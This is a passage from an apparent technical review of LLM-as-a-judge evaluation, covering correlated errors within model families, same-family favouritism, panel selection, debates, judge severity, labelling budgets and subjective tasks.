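Three calls split across three families beat three calls to one family by 1.9 points on average. But the best three-family trio beat the best single family by only 0.5 points, and the best single judge, which was right 92.1% of the time, did slightly better than the average three-family trio. The weakest judge was right only 76.3% of the time, so much of the average gain probably came from outvoting weak models. A developer who knows which model is best for the task has less to gain from mixing families.

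The larger panels' reported accuracies are probably a little too high. An expert checked the 1,416 products on which the majority of the 21 judges disagreed with the original synthetic label. For the rest, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label that the panel and the generator agreed on. They audited 400 of those labels and found 3% wrong, and the main results count such shared mistakes as correct.

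The gap between 0.53 and 0.34 is much wider than the family difference of 0.047 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, most likely because the two studies compared different things. In *SynthAVE*, two judges from the same family were the same model with different prompts. Kohli compared different models from the same developer, but had only two such pairs (GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 4 Maverick with Llama 4 Scout), which is too few to say much about families in general. The kind of item may also matter, since the family difference rose to 0.109 on RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed. *SynthAVE* is therefore good evidence that rewording one model's prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model, but it doesn't settle how alike two different models from one developer are.

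Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, provide better evidence on that question. They showed 12 models medical exam questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. This is close to what a pass/fail judge does without a reference answer. Correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between OpenAI models and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. The difference was smaller on MMLU, a general exam, where correlations were about 0.8 between OpenAI models and 0.6 to 0.7 between models from different families.

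These are correlations between hidden "difficulty scores" in a statistical model, and they run higher than the error correlations used so far. The model assumes that each language model errs when its hidden score on an item falls below a threshold, and that part of every score is common to all of them. If all the models have the same error rate $\epsilon$ and every pair has hidden correlation $\rho$, then even an unlimited number of them, combined in the best possible way, would still have an error rate of

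$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the lowest possible error rate is 16.6% when $\rho$ is 0.75, a typical value within OpenAI's family on the medical questions. It is 10.5% when $\rho$ is 0.45, a typical value across families. On that kind of task, then, choosing different families could matter more than adding any number of judges from the same one.

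A second judge from the same family is also a weak check on the first one's biases. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model audited the verdicts of a Qwen judge that had seen misleading cues, such as a hint about which answer the user preferred. Qwen auditors recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to bias. Auditors from other families could do better, but the best one depended on the bias.

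Even judges of different types from different vendors may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are automatic judges of another kind sold by other companies, and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors.

### Measuring family favouritism

Favouritism is hard to measure because when a judge prefers its own family's outputs, those outputs may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly wrong the obvious calculation can be.

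The experiment used answers to 194 prompts from four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own text, so any preference was for the family. A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons that family won, counting ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order as half a win.

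The simplest measure of family bias compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, because it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looks fair, because it gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

But the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers more support than Yi's, 54.4% compared with 42.1%. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the candidate fixed and measure how much more support it gets from its own family's judge than from the other three.

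| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Lift (points) | Obvious calculation (nearest point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

All four lifts are positive, averaging 6.7 points, and Yi's judge turns out to be as partial as Qwen's. A little algebra explains the change. Write the support that judge $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

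$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the average quality of a candidate's answers as judged by all four judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support a particular judge gives that candidate. Both terms are defined to sum to zero across families. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the other three candidates gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with favouritism. Comparing its scores for its own family with the other three judges' scores for that family gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, because $b_f$ cancels. In these data, the first comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so it mostly measured which family wrote better answers.

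The corrected score shows that judges disagree along family lines, but not which judge is right. Yi's answers may have real merits that the Yi judge detects and the others miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues added blind human verdicts to a statistical model of the judges' choices. If real quality explained the favouritism, the same-family effect should have shrunk, but it barely changed (0.370 without the human verdicts, 0.382 with them). This is useful but fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the items.

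Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, since predictable text may also be better.

The size of the lift depends on the set-up. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Each of those pairs counted as half a win for both sides, which hides any favouritism in them. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the average lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group, so the figure may overstate the general effect. Other reasonable set-ups, such as different ways of treating ties, gave average lifts from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

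The judges were also small by current standards, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini line. Newer models still have the related problem of favouring their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026) ran a medical test with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among the judges. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than other judges ranked them.

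Judges often favour models from their own family, but not always. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that grade text about images, and in 9 of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

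### When to leave a family out

Awuni and colleagues also counted how often the choice of judges changed the outcome of a pairwise comparison, relative to a balanced panel with one judge from each of the four families. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons when one judge in the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, in 22.1% when the Qwen judge was used alone, and in 58.3% when the Gemma judge was used alone.

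Not all of this is favouritism. The Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the outputs changed, so its verdicts depended mostly on position. Removing any one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, so any change of judges would produce some of the 18.5%. The balanced panel can also be wrong, and nobody knows how many of the changed outcomes were changes for the worse.

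If favouritism is the only worry, a developer can often avoid it by choosing a judge unrelated to the candidates. One capable judge from a third family is enough to compare a Qwen assistant with a Llama assistant. When both candidates are versions of an assistant built on the same model, even a related judge may do, because its favouritism should help both about equally. That favouritism would still inflate both pass rates, which matters if the team has set a minimum score for release.

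Excluding judges related to the candidates is harder when the candidates come from most of the families that could supply a good judge, as on a public leaderboard. A mixed panel that gives each family equal weight is then the better choice. If the verdicts of four judges are averaged and each candidate is related to one of them, each candidate gains a quarter of its family's lift. In Awuni and colleagues' data, that is 1.9 points each for Qwen and Yi, 2.1 for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. Most of the advantage cancels out when the candidates are compared, but Llama is left about one point behind. Adding a second, similar Qwen judge would raise Qwen's gain to 3.0 points and cut Yi's to 1.5.

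Another option is to keep the panel but ignore each judge's verdicts on its own family. Only the Llama and Gemma judges would then decide between Qwen and Yi. This doesn't depend on the lifts cancelling out, but each comparison has fewer judges, and two judges can tie.

A mixed panel is also worth considering when the main worry is shared mistakes, because a single outside judge has its own blind spots. In either case, the developer needs to know what each model was built on, since a company's own model may be a modified Qwen under another name. Awuni and colleagues also mention preference leakage, a related problem that can arise when the judge's family supplied training data for the candidate. A simple precaution is to recompute the result with each family's judges removed in turn. If the winner changes, the margin is too small to rely on.

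### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues prove that the five most accurate judges make the best panel of five if the judges' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the top five may be closely related models. On the medical questions, four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI, and the fourth of them added little to what the others had already contributed.

Their alternative starts with the most accurate model and then keeps adding the one that provides the most new information about the right label, given the verdicts already in hand. They measure this in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question that starts at even odds. For a candidate judge $j$ and a panel so far $S$, the gain is the conditional mutual information

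$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

where $Y$ is the right label, $X_j$ is the new judge's verdict and $X_S$ is the set of verdicts from the current panel. Suppose the panel so far is a single judge that is right 85% of the time, on a test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. A second judge that always gives the same verdict adds nothing, though it is also right 85% of the time. A weaker judge that is right 75% of the time but errs independently adds about 0.10 bits.

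If errors are equally likely on good and bad outputs, the gain splits into three parts:

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

The first part rewards accuracy and the second penalizes verdicts that overlap with the panel's. The third measures how closely the new judge's errors ($E_j$) are related to the panel's ($E_S$), and it counts in the judge's favour because a combining rule that has learned which judges fail together can discount their joint vote. A method that uses only the first two parts undervalues strong judges whose errors are related to the panel's. On the medical questions, it picked GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) and then two models that were only 66.0% and 66.8% accurate.

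With all three parts included, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two are both from OpenAI, so the method doesn't limit each family to one judge. It selects a second judge from the same family when that judge is good enough, then selects from other families.

The improvement was small. The five chosen models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. The five most accurate models were therefore no better than their best member, while the chosen five beat GPT-5-chat by about 0.6 points but required five times as many calls. On MMLU, the best panel had six models and an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and about 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone.

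Other studies also show that neither accuracy nor diversity is enough by itself. Li and colleagues made panels both more accurate and more diverse by replacing at most two top-ranked judges that duplicated the rest. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that choosing models only for accuracy failed on some tasks, as did choosing them only for diversity, though it studied combinations of models that answer questions, not judge panels.

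The greatest obstacle for most developers is having too few labels. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 labelled items to estimate the information terms and to learn the most likely label for each pattern of verdicts. Five pass/fail judges can produce 32 patterns and ten can produce 1,024, so with a few hundred labels many patterns would be rare or missing. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared learning a label for each pattern with simpler rules that weight each judge or average the scores. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 tests on real data, though the difference was clear in only 11. Zhu, Xie and Rao conclude that another judge is worth adding only if there are enough labels to learn what it contributes.

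With 200 labelled outputs and a majority vote, counting the panel's errors is more practical than estimating bits. A three-judge panel is wrong whenever at least two of its judges are wrong. In an invented example, three related judges make 20, 22 and 24 errors, and at least two of them are wrong on 19 outputs. Three judges from different families make 20, 28 and 30 errors, but at least two are wrong on only 12. The second panel is better, although two of its judges are worse than any in the first. The comparison should also include the best single judge, which makes 20 errors at a third of the cost.

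The winning panel then needs to be tested on outputs that weren't used to choose it. A pool of 12 judges contains 220 possible trios, and with only 200 labels, one of those trios is likely to look good by luck.

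## One strong judge against a panel: what the comparisons show

Much of the apparent conflict among published comparisons of panels with single judges comes from which single judge the panel had to beat. Verga and colleagues' panel of three small models beat GPT-4, while Kohli's panel of nine lost to its own best member on three of four datasets.

### Three baselines

Researchers can compare a panel with its average member, with its best member, or with the member that a developer would have picked beforehand from a few labelled outputs. Suppose three judges grade 200 outputs that an expert has already labelled. (The numbers are invented.)

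| | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 16 | 92% |
| Judge B | 36 | 82% |
| Judge C | 44 | 78% |
| Average member | 32 | 84% |
| Majority of the three | 22 | 89% |

The majority makes 31% fewer errors than the average member but six more errors than Judge A. Depending on which comparison is used, a paper could report from the same data that panels work or that a panel costs three times as much as a single judge and performs worse.

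The average member is a fair baseline for a developer who would otherwise choose a judge blindly, but the best member is a harder and slightly unfair one, because identifying it takes labelled outputs. Most developers are somewhere between choosing blindly and knowing which judge is best. A developer who tries to find Judge A gets 92% accuracy if they succeed and about 80% if they pick one of the others, so the panel, at 89%, is the better choice unless their chance of success is above about 75%. That chance is roughly two in three with 10 labelled outputs and about four in five with 20. When the judges are closer in accuracy, finding the best one takes more labels, but picking the wrong one loses less accuracy.

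If the judges give scores and the panel averages them, the panel can't have more bias than its average member. For three judges with biases $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$,

$$\left|\frac{b_1+b_2+b_3}{3}\right| \le \frac{|b_1|+|b_2|+|b_3|}{3}$$

If two judges overrate by 0.30 and 0.10 points and a third underrates by 0.05, their average overrates by about 0.12. That is better than the judges' average error of 0.15, but more than twice the best judge's error of 0.05. A majority vote on pass/fail verdicts is not guaranteed to do as well as the average judge, since two wrong judges can outvote a right one.

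Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that groups of three different models had about a third less bias on sentiment and toxicity ratings than the average single judge, with the largest single improvement coming from the second judge. Arithmetic guaranteed that the groups would do no worse than that average, but the size of the reduction is still informative, because it would have been zero if all the models had been biased in the same direction. The result is a good reason to prefer two judges to one chosen without testing, but it doesn't show that two judges beat one that the developer has tested.

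### Panels against their best member

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) made the harder comparison with 16 small models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models graded answers to eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the full response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. Each set-up produced 64,824 verdicts. Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges.

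The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the ten panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best panel's lead of 0.06 points is about 39 verdicts, or half the standard error of 0.12 points. Laddha and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call Phi-4 more accurate than any panel they tried, because one panel scored higher. However, that panel made three times as many calls for no measurable gain.

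The best panel hardly beat its average member either. Its three judges averaged 89.27% accuracy, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. The judges evidently shared most of their mistakes, though some of these may have been errors in the scoring. A script determined the correct verdicts by extracting each response's final answer and comparing it with the reference, so whenever it misread an answer, every judge that read it correctly would have been marked wrong. Developers also have little need for an LLM judge where a script can settle the verdict. The study is strong evidence that good judges give similar verdicts on this sort of task, but weaker evidence about outputs that only a careful reader can grade.

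Combining judges may help weak ones more than strong ones. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 631 debate speeches, averaging about 600 words, from 1 to 5. They measured how closely each judge's ranking followed the average rating from the 15 people who had scored each speech. Combining three of the weaker judges, GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, improved agreement by 5 points, while combining the strong judges had no effect. This is probably because much of a weak judge's error is random and partly cancels out in an average, whereas strong judges mostly make the same errors.

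A third study looks better for panels, which beat their best member in every test. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. The table shows the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed which answer was preferred, so lower is better.

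| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models: best member | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong models: panel of three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Weaker models: best member | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker models: panel of three | 11.6% | 40.0% |

Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change to make a judge's preferences a consistent ranking, without contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The panels improved on their best member on this measure too, by 2% to 15%.

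Both measures assess consistency without using the correct answers, so a judge that always preferred the longer response would get a perfect score on both. Feng and colleagues defend the measures by showing that, across 13 models, those with less consistent verdicts also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But that result compares different models, and a vote can make verdicts more consistent by smoothing out random changes without correcting the errors the panel's judges share. On the hard pairs, where a developer would most want help, the strong panel's improvement was half a percentage point.

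### Repeated runs and debates

A developer can also run one judge several times and take a vote. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between such runs, using a temperature of 0.7 so that the verdicts could vary. On LLMBar, the set of answer pairs built to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula for effective votes, five runs of a Qwen3 judge are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five runs of a MiniMax judge at most 1.37.

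Five runs raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this small gain is a poor test of voting. By Condorcet's argument, voting over independent runs lowers the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time. The majority vote of five independent runs would have been right only 43% of the time. The correlations between runs are better evidence. When Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of repeated runs on LLMBar by assuming independence, they were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for the measured correlation reduced the error to 0.8 points.

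Money for extra grading can be better spent on a stronger judge or on more responses to grade. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B as the judge raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked each AI system the same 120 professional questions about office documents three times and graded each set of responses three times. A system's score varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of responses as between gradings of the same set. They concluded that the budget was better spent on collecting more responses than on rerunning the judges.

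Laddha and colleagues tested debates in which three judges gave verdicts independently, then criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Every debate scored lower than its strongest member did alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy working alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its best participant. A verdict of only "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, and a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that had been right.

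Feng and colleagues found similar results with a different design, in which one model played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. Debate raised Qwen3-4B's share of inconsistent pairs from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy version and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard one. Qwen3-30B also got worse on the easy version, from 18.0% to 26.1%, but improved on the hard one, from 64.9% to 51.8%. Debates with fewer rounds, different characters or simultaneous speaking all did worse than no debate.

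Yang and colleagues report the opposite, with some large gains. When Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. With Qwen3-4B in place of Qwen3-1.7B, it rose 24.3 points to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weak judge may have lowered first-round accuracy without improving the final verdict.

Even the rise is hard to interpret. If the software couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. A judge whose first reply was garbled and whose second was clear could therefore appear to have improved because of the debate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how often this happened, because they didn't save the raw replies or record which ones had failed. They present the result as a reason to keep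 better logs.

These results suggest that it is better for judges to vote before they see one another's answers, at least for pass/fail verdicts and choices between two outputs.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges also differ in severity, meaning how readily they fail an output. This can make a panel look more varied than it is. If three judges would rank the outputs identically and differ only in where they draw the line between pass and fail, the majority verdict always matches the middle judge's, so the developer could get the same verdicts from that judge alone without paying for the other two.

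Real judges differ in other ways too, but they differ considerably in severity. For the office benchmark, Shaik and colleagues broke the expert answers to 120 professional questions into 5,414 separate claims. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each decided whether a response made each claim, and the majority verdict was final. Most of the disagreement involved Gemini, which was stricter than the other two. Panels of two judges matched the three-judge verdict on 78% to 89% of claims. Two judges who agree already form a majority of the three, so the pair must have split on the other 11% to 22%.

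Shaik and colleagues take this as evidence that each judge contributes something, since no pair reproduces the full panel's verdicts. Each judge does cast deciding votes, but the comparison doesn't show whether those votes improve the verdicts, because it uses the panel's own majority as the reference rather than expert grades.

The gap in leniency between judges was extreme in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test with hard exam questions. On the 124 items where nearly all the judge set-ups agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash (a different model from the strict one in the office benchmark) made 27 errors, all of them wrong answers that it passed. GPT-5.6 Terra made 57 errors, all of them right answers that it failed. Gemini's leniency may be partly favouritism towards its own model family, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers.

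A developer can make a single judge stricter or more lenient by changing its prompt. In the same test, gpt-oss 120b made 25 errors in 1,200 verdicts with a minimal prompt, and 16 of them were missed failures. With a long prompt that spelled out what counts as correct, it made 29 errors, of which only 4 were missed failures. Overall accuracy hardly changed in that case, but adjusting severity can also reduce it. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.79% to 76.59%, while that of Qwen3-14B changed by 0.11 percentage points.

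If all the judges are too strict, combining them doesn't help. Sternlicht and colleagues found that strong judges generally gave debate speeches lower scores than people did, especially speeches written by older software. Similarly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that every LLM judge gave lower ratings on average than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded texts. On a set of essays by language learners, the judges agreed with one another about twice as well as they agreed with the human ratings (0.38 compared with 0.18, on a version of kappa for ordered scales). A developer who measured only the agreement within the panel would have been reassured. A small set of human ratings would have exposed the problem and might have let the developer correct for it.

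### What human labels buy

Human labels can identify the best judge, set the weights in a panel, and test whether the winner is really better. Each job needs its own labels, because a winner looks too good on the examples that picked it. In their study of small labelling budgets, Zhu, Xie and Rao write this as

$$n_{\text{total}} = n_{\text{select}} + n_{\text{fit}} + n_{\text{validate}}$$

and suggest dividing the labels roughly 1:2:1. With 200 labels, a developer would use 50 to rank the judges, 100 to fit the rule that combines their verdicts, and 50 to choose among the resulting candidates. A plain majority vote has no weights to fit, so a developer who uses one can spend those 100 labels on choosing and testing.

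Fifty labels can't separate many candidates. The error from picking a lucky winner grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |C|}{n_{\text{validate}}}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidates. Cutting a list of 42 candidates to three nearly halves this bound, which would otherwise take more than three times as many validation labels. Even a choice between two judges can be difficult. Suppose they are right 88% and 85% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The better one will come out ahead about 79% of the time with 100 labels and about 95% of the time with 400.

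The available labels also determine how complex the combining rule can be. The simpler rules, which average the verdicts or give each judge one weight, won 16 of Zhu, Xie and Rao's 20 tests. The pattern method learns a separate answer for every combination of verdicts, such as "A and C pass, B fails". The tests used four datasets and a pool of seven judges, mostly small open models. The table shows results for the smallest and largest fitting budgets on each dataset. Error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual label, and the last column is the average number of judges the pattern method used.

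| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Error, pattern method | Error, simpler rules | Judges used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0259 | 0.0238 | 2.6 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0251 | 0.0225 | 3.6 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2257 | 0.2285 | 2.4 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.2031 | 0.1857 | 4.1 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.0559 | 0.0511 | 1.5 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.0454 | 0.0435 | 2.5 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 0.2395 | 0.2383 | 2.4 |
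| Arena100K | 400 | 0.2331 | 0.2324 | 2.7 |

In every test, the pattern method used fewer than the seven available judges on average, and it used more of them when it had more labels. On SummEval, a set of graded summaries, it used only one or two judges when it had 32 labels for fitting. The second column leaves out another 200 to 600 labels that each test used to rank the judges and validate the result. A developer with 50 labels in total therefore has fewer than any test in the table used.

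The main weakness of the pattern method is that some patterns are rare or missing in the fitting data. With 20 fitting labels on LLMBar, about 10% of the test items had a pattern of verdicts that never appeared during fitting. The pattern method is the right choice when the correct label depends on the combination of verdicts in a way that no weighted sum can express. Zhu, Xie and Rao built an artificial example in which the label depended on six judges jointly, and the method's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every pattern. They found little dependence of this kind in the real datasets.

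Judges can be given different weights even without labels. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues) adds a parameter for each judge's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise wins into a ranking. The ranking and the reliabilities are estimated together from the judges' comparisons alone. This method consistently beat plain averaging on benchmarks of generated text, so equal weights aren't always the best choice for a developer without labels. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked how rarely each judge contradicted itself, so they help identify an erratic judge but offer less protection against one that is consistently wrong.

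Zhu, Xie and Rao advise starting with one strong judge, a simple average and one or two weighted combinations, and adding complexity only if it does better on the validation labels. None of these studies directly compares a panel with a judge chosen using a few dozen labels, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer. The developer can run that test on their own data if they hold back some labels for it.

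### The best case for each side

A developer with one judge has one prompt to write and one set of mistakes to read. If the judge keeps passing answers that leave out a required warning, the developer can add a rule about warnings and check whether the new prompt works. With three judges, the same rule might fix one, do nothing for the second and make the third too strict. Three judges also produce three sets of explanations to audit, and a provider's update may change how any of them judges.

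This kind of attention can help more than extra votes. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, letting Qwen2.5-7B reason before giving a verdict raised its accuracy from 77.45% to 86.62%. The same change lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 89.55% to 87.17%, so developers have to test it on their own judge. Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This took one additional call per question and reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16.1%, more than either of their panels did.

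The case for a panel is that a developer may pick the wrong judge, or pick the right one for a task that later changes. Qwen2.5-7B, giving immediate verdicts, was right 95.9% of the time on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning, a drop that a developer who had checked it only on mathematics would have missed. Phi-4 was the best of Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges at right-or-wrong verdicts but ninth at scoring chat conversations, where its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning was fifth at right-or-wrong verdicts but ranked first at scoring conversations, with a correlation of 0.57.

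The ranking of larger models also changes from one dataset to another. Yang and colleagues compared judges on three sets of answer pairs, and GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. The ranking can change even when the task stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten models as judges of toxicity under 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale, and GLM-5.3 came first in four of them and ninth in two.

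A panel protects against this kind of bad luck because its other members can outvote a judge that turns out to be unsuited to the task. The drawback is that the developer pays for the extra judges on every output, including the great majority that any of the judges would have graded correctly. Calling the other judges only on doubtful outputs reduces this cost. The protection is most valuable at the start of a project, when there are few labels and the outputs are still changing. If a few hundred labels later show that one member does as well as the vote, the developer can drop the others from daily use and bring them back, along with a fresh batch of labels, whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

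## Subjective tasks: when disagreement is information

If judges disagree about who was mayor of New York in 1882, at least one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, they may be split much as people would be. Whether to follow the common advice to use more judges for subjective tasks depends on how subjective the task is and what the developer wants to learn from the votes.

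### From checkable answers to taste

Evaluation tasks vary in how subjective they are. A record can settle some answers, such as the mayor's name. Other tasks are more subjective but have written criteria, such as rating from 0 to 4 how well a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) explains the reason for the change. Toxicity is harder to judge because readers who understand the question still answer it differently. Matters of taste are the most subjective, such as choosing between two sound home-workout plans.

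Raters often disagree even when they have written criteria. He, Shan and colleagues (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, each scored by six people. When scoring how well a message explained the reason for the change, all six gave the same score on 21% of messages. For how well it described the change itself, they did so on only 8.5%. On nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

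LLM judges tend to disagree with people on items where people also disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 models with held-out labels from human coders. In the studies where the coders were fairly consistent, agreement averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Low agreement on a contested task is therefore weak evidence of a bad judge, and adding a second judge won't make the question clearer.

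### The majority view and the division behind it

The advice to use more judges for subjective tasks mixes two aims. A developer may want the majority view, for example to hide comments that most readers would call toxic. Or they may want to know how readers divide, for example to find comments that don't bother most readers but that a large minority find threatening.

Suppose 60% of readers call a comment toxic, and so do all nine judges on a panel. The panel is right about the majority, but its unanimous vote doesn't show that readers were divided, because the vote would have been the same if every reader had found the comment toxic.

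The size of the loss can be put in numbers. Readers divide 0.6 to 0.4 and the panel divides 1 to 0, so the squared distance between them is

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.4)^2 = 0.32$$

A single reader picked at random would also miss the true division, by a distance of 0.32 if the reader says "toxic" and 0.72 if not, which averages 0.48. For $m$ random readers the expected distance is $0.48/m$. The panel's 0.32 equals 0.48/1.5, so the nine judges describe the division about as well as one and a half readers would. Unanimous panels do worst when readers are closely divided, which is when the division matters most. On a comment that 90% of readers call toxic, the same unanimous panel would do as well as nine readers.

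### Thirty-two judges and their human equivalent

Unlike effective votes, this measure compares the panel's vote shares with people's. Li and colleagues applied it to their 32 judges, asking each judge once, at temperature zero, to label 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks. For toxicity, they used a somewhat different set of 32 judges and 1,000 online comments with at least 50 human votes each (176,251 in all).

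The table gives each panel's worth in randomly chosen human raters. The last two rows are explained below.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 judges | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Estimated ceiling with more models | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 | not estimated |
| Five most accurate judges | 2.13 | 2.49 | 2.77 | 1.18 |
| Those five after two swaps | 2.55 | 3.26 | 3.08 | 1.52 |

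The ceiling assumes that any added models would resemble the existing 32 on average. If so, doubling the panel to 64 would add between 0.04 and 0.12 of a human rater. A fixed correction would not help much either, because on the language-inference tasks a constant bias towards some labels accounted for at most 11% of the squared distance, and the rest varied from item to item.

The judges may have been good at finding the majority view despite these low numbers. If comments were spread evenly from 0% to 100% "toxic" votes, a panel that unanimously backed the human majority on every one would be worth exactly two raters by this measure. Much of the gap between 32 judges and 1.49 raters probably arises because each judge gives only the most likely label, which leaves out the minority view.

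A developer could instead ask a judge to estimate what share of readers would say "toxic". Li and colleagues didn't try this, and it may not work well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier research by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement.

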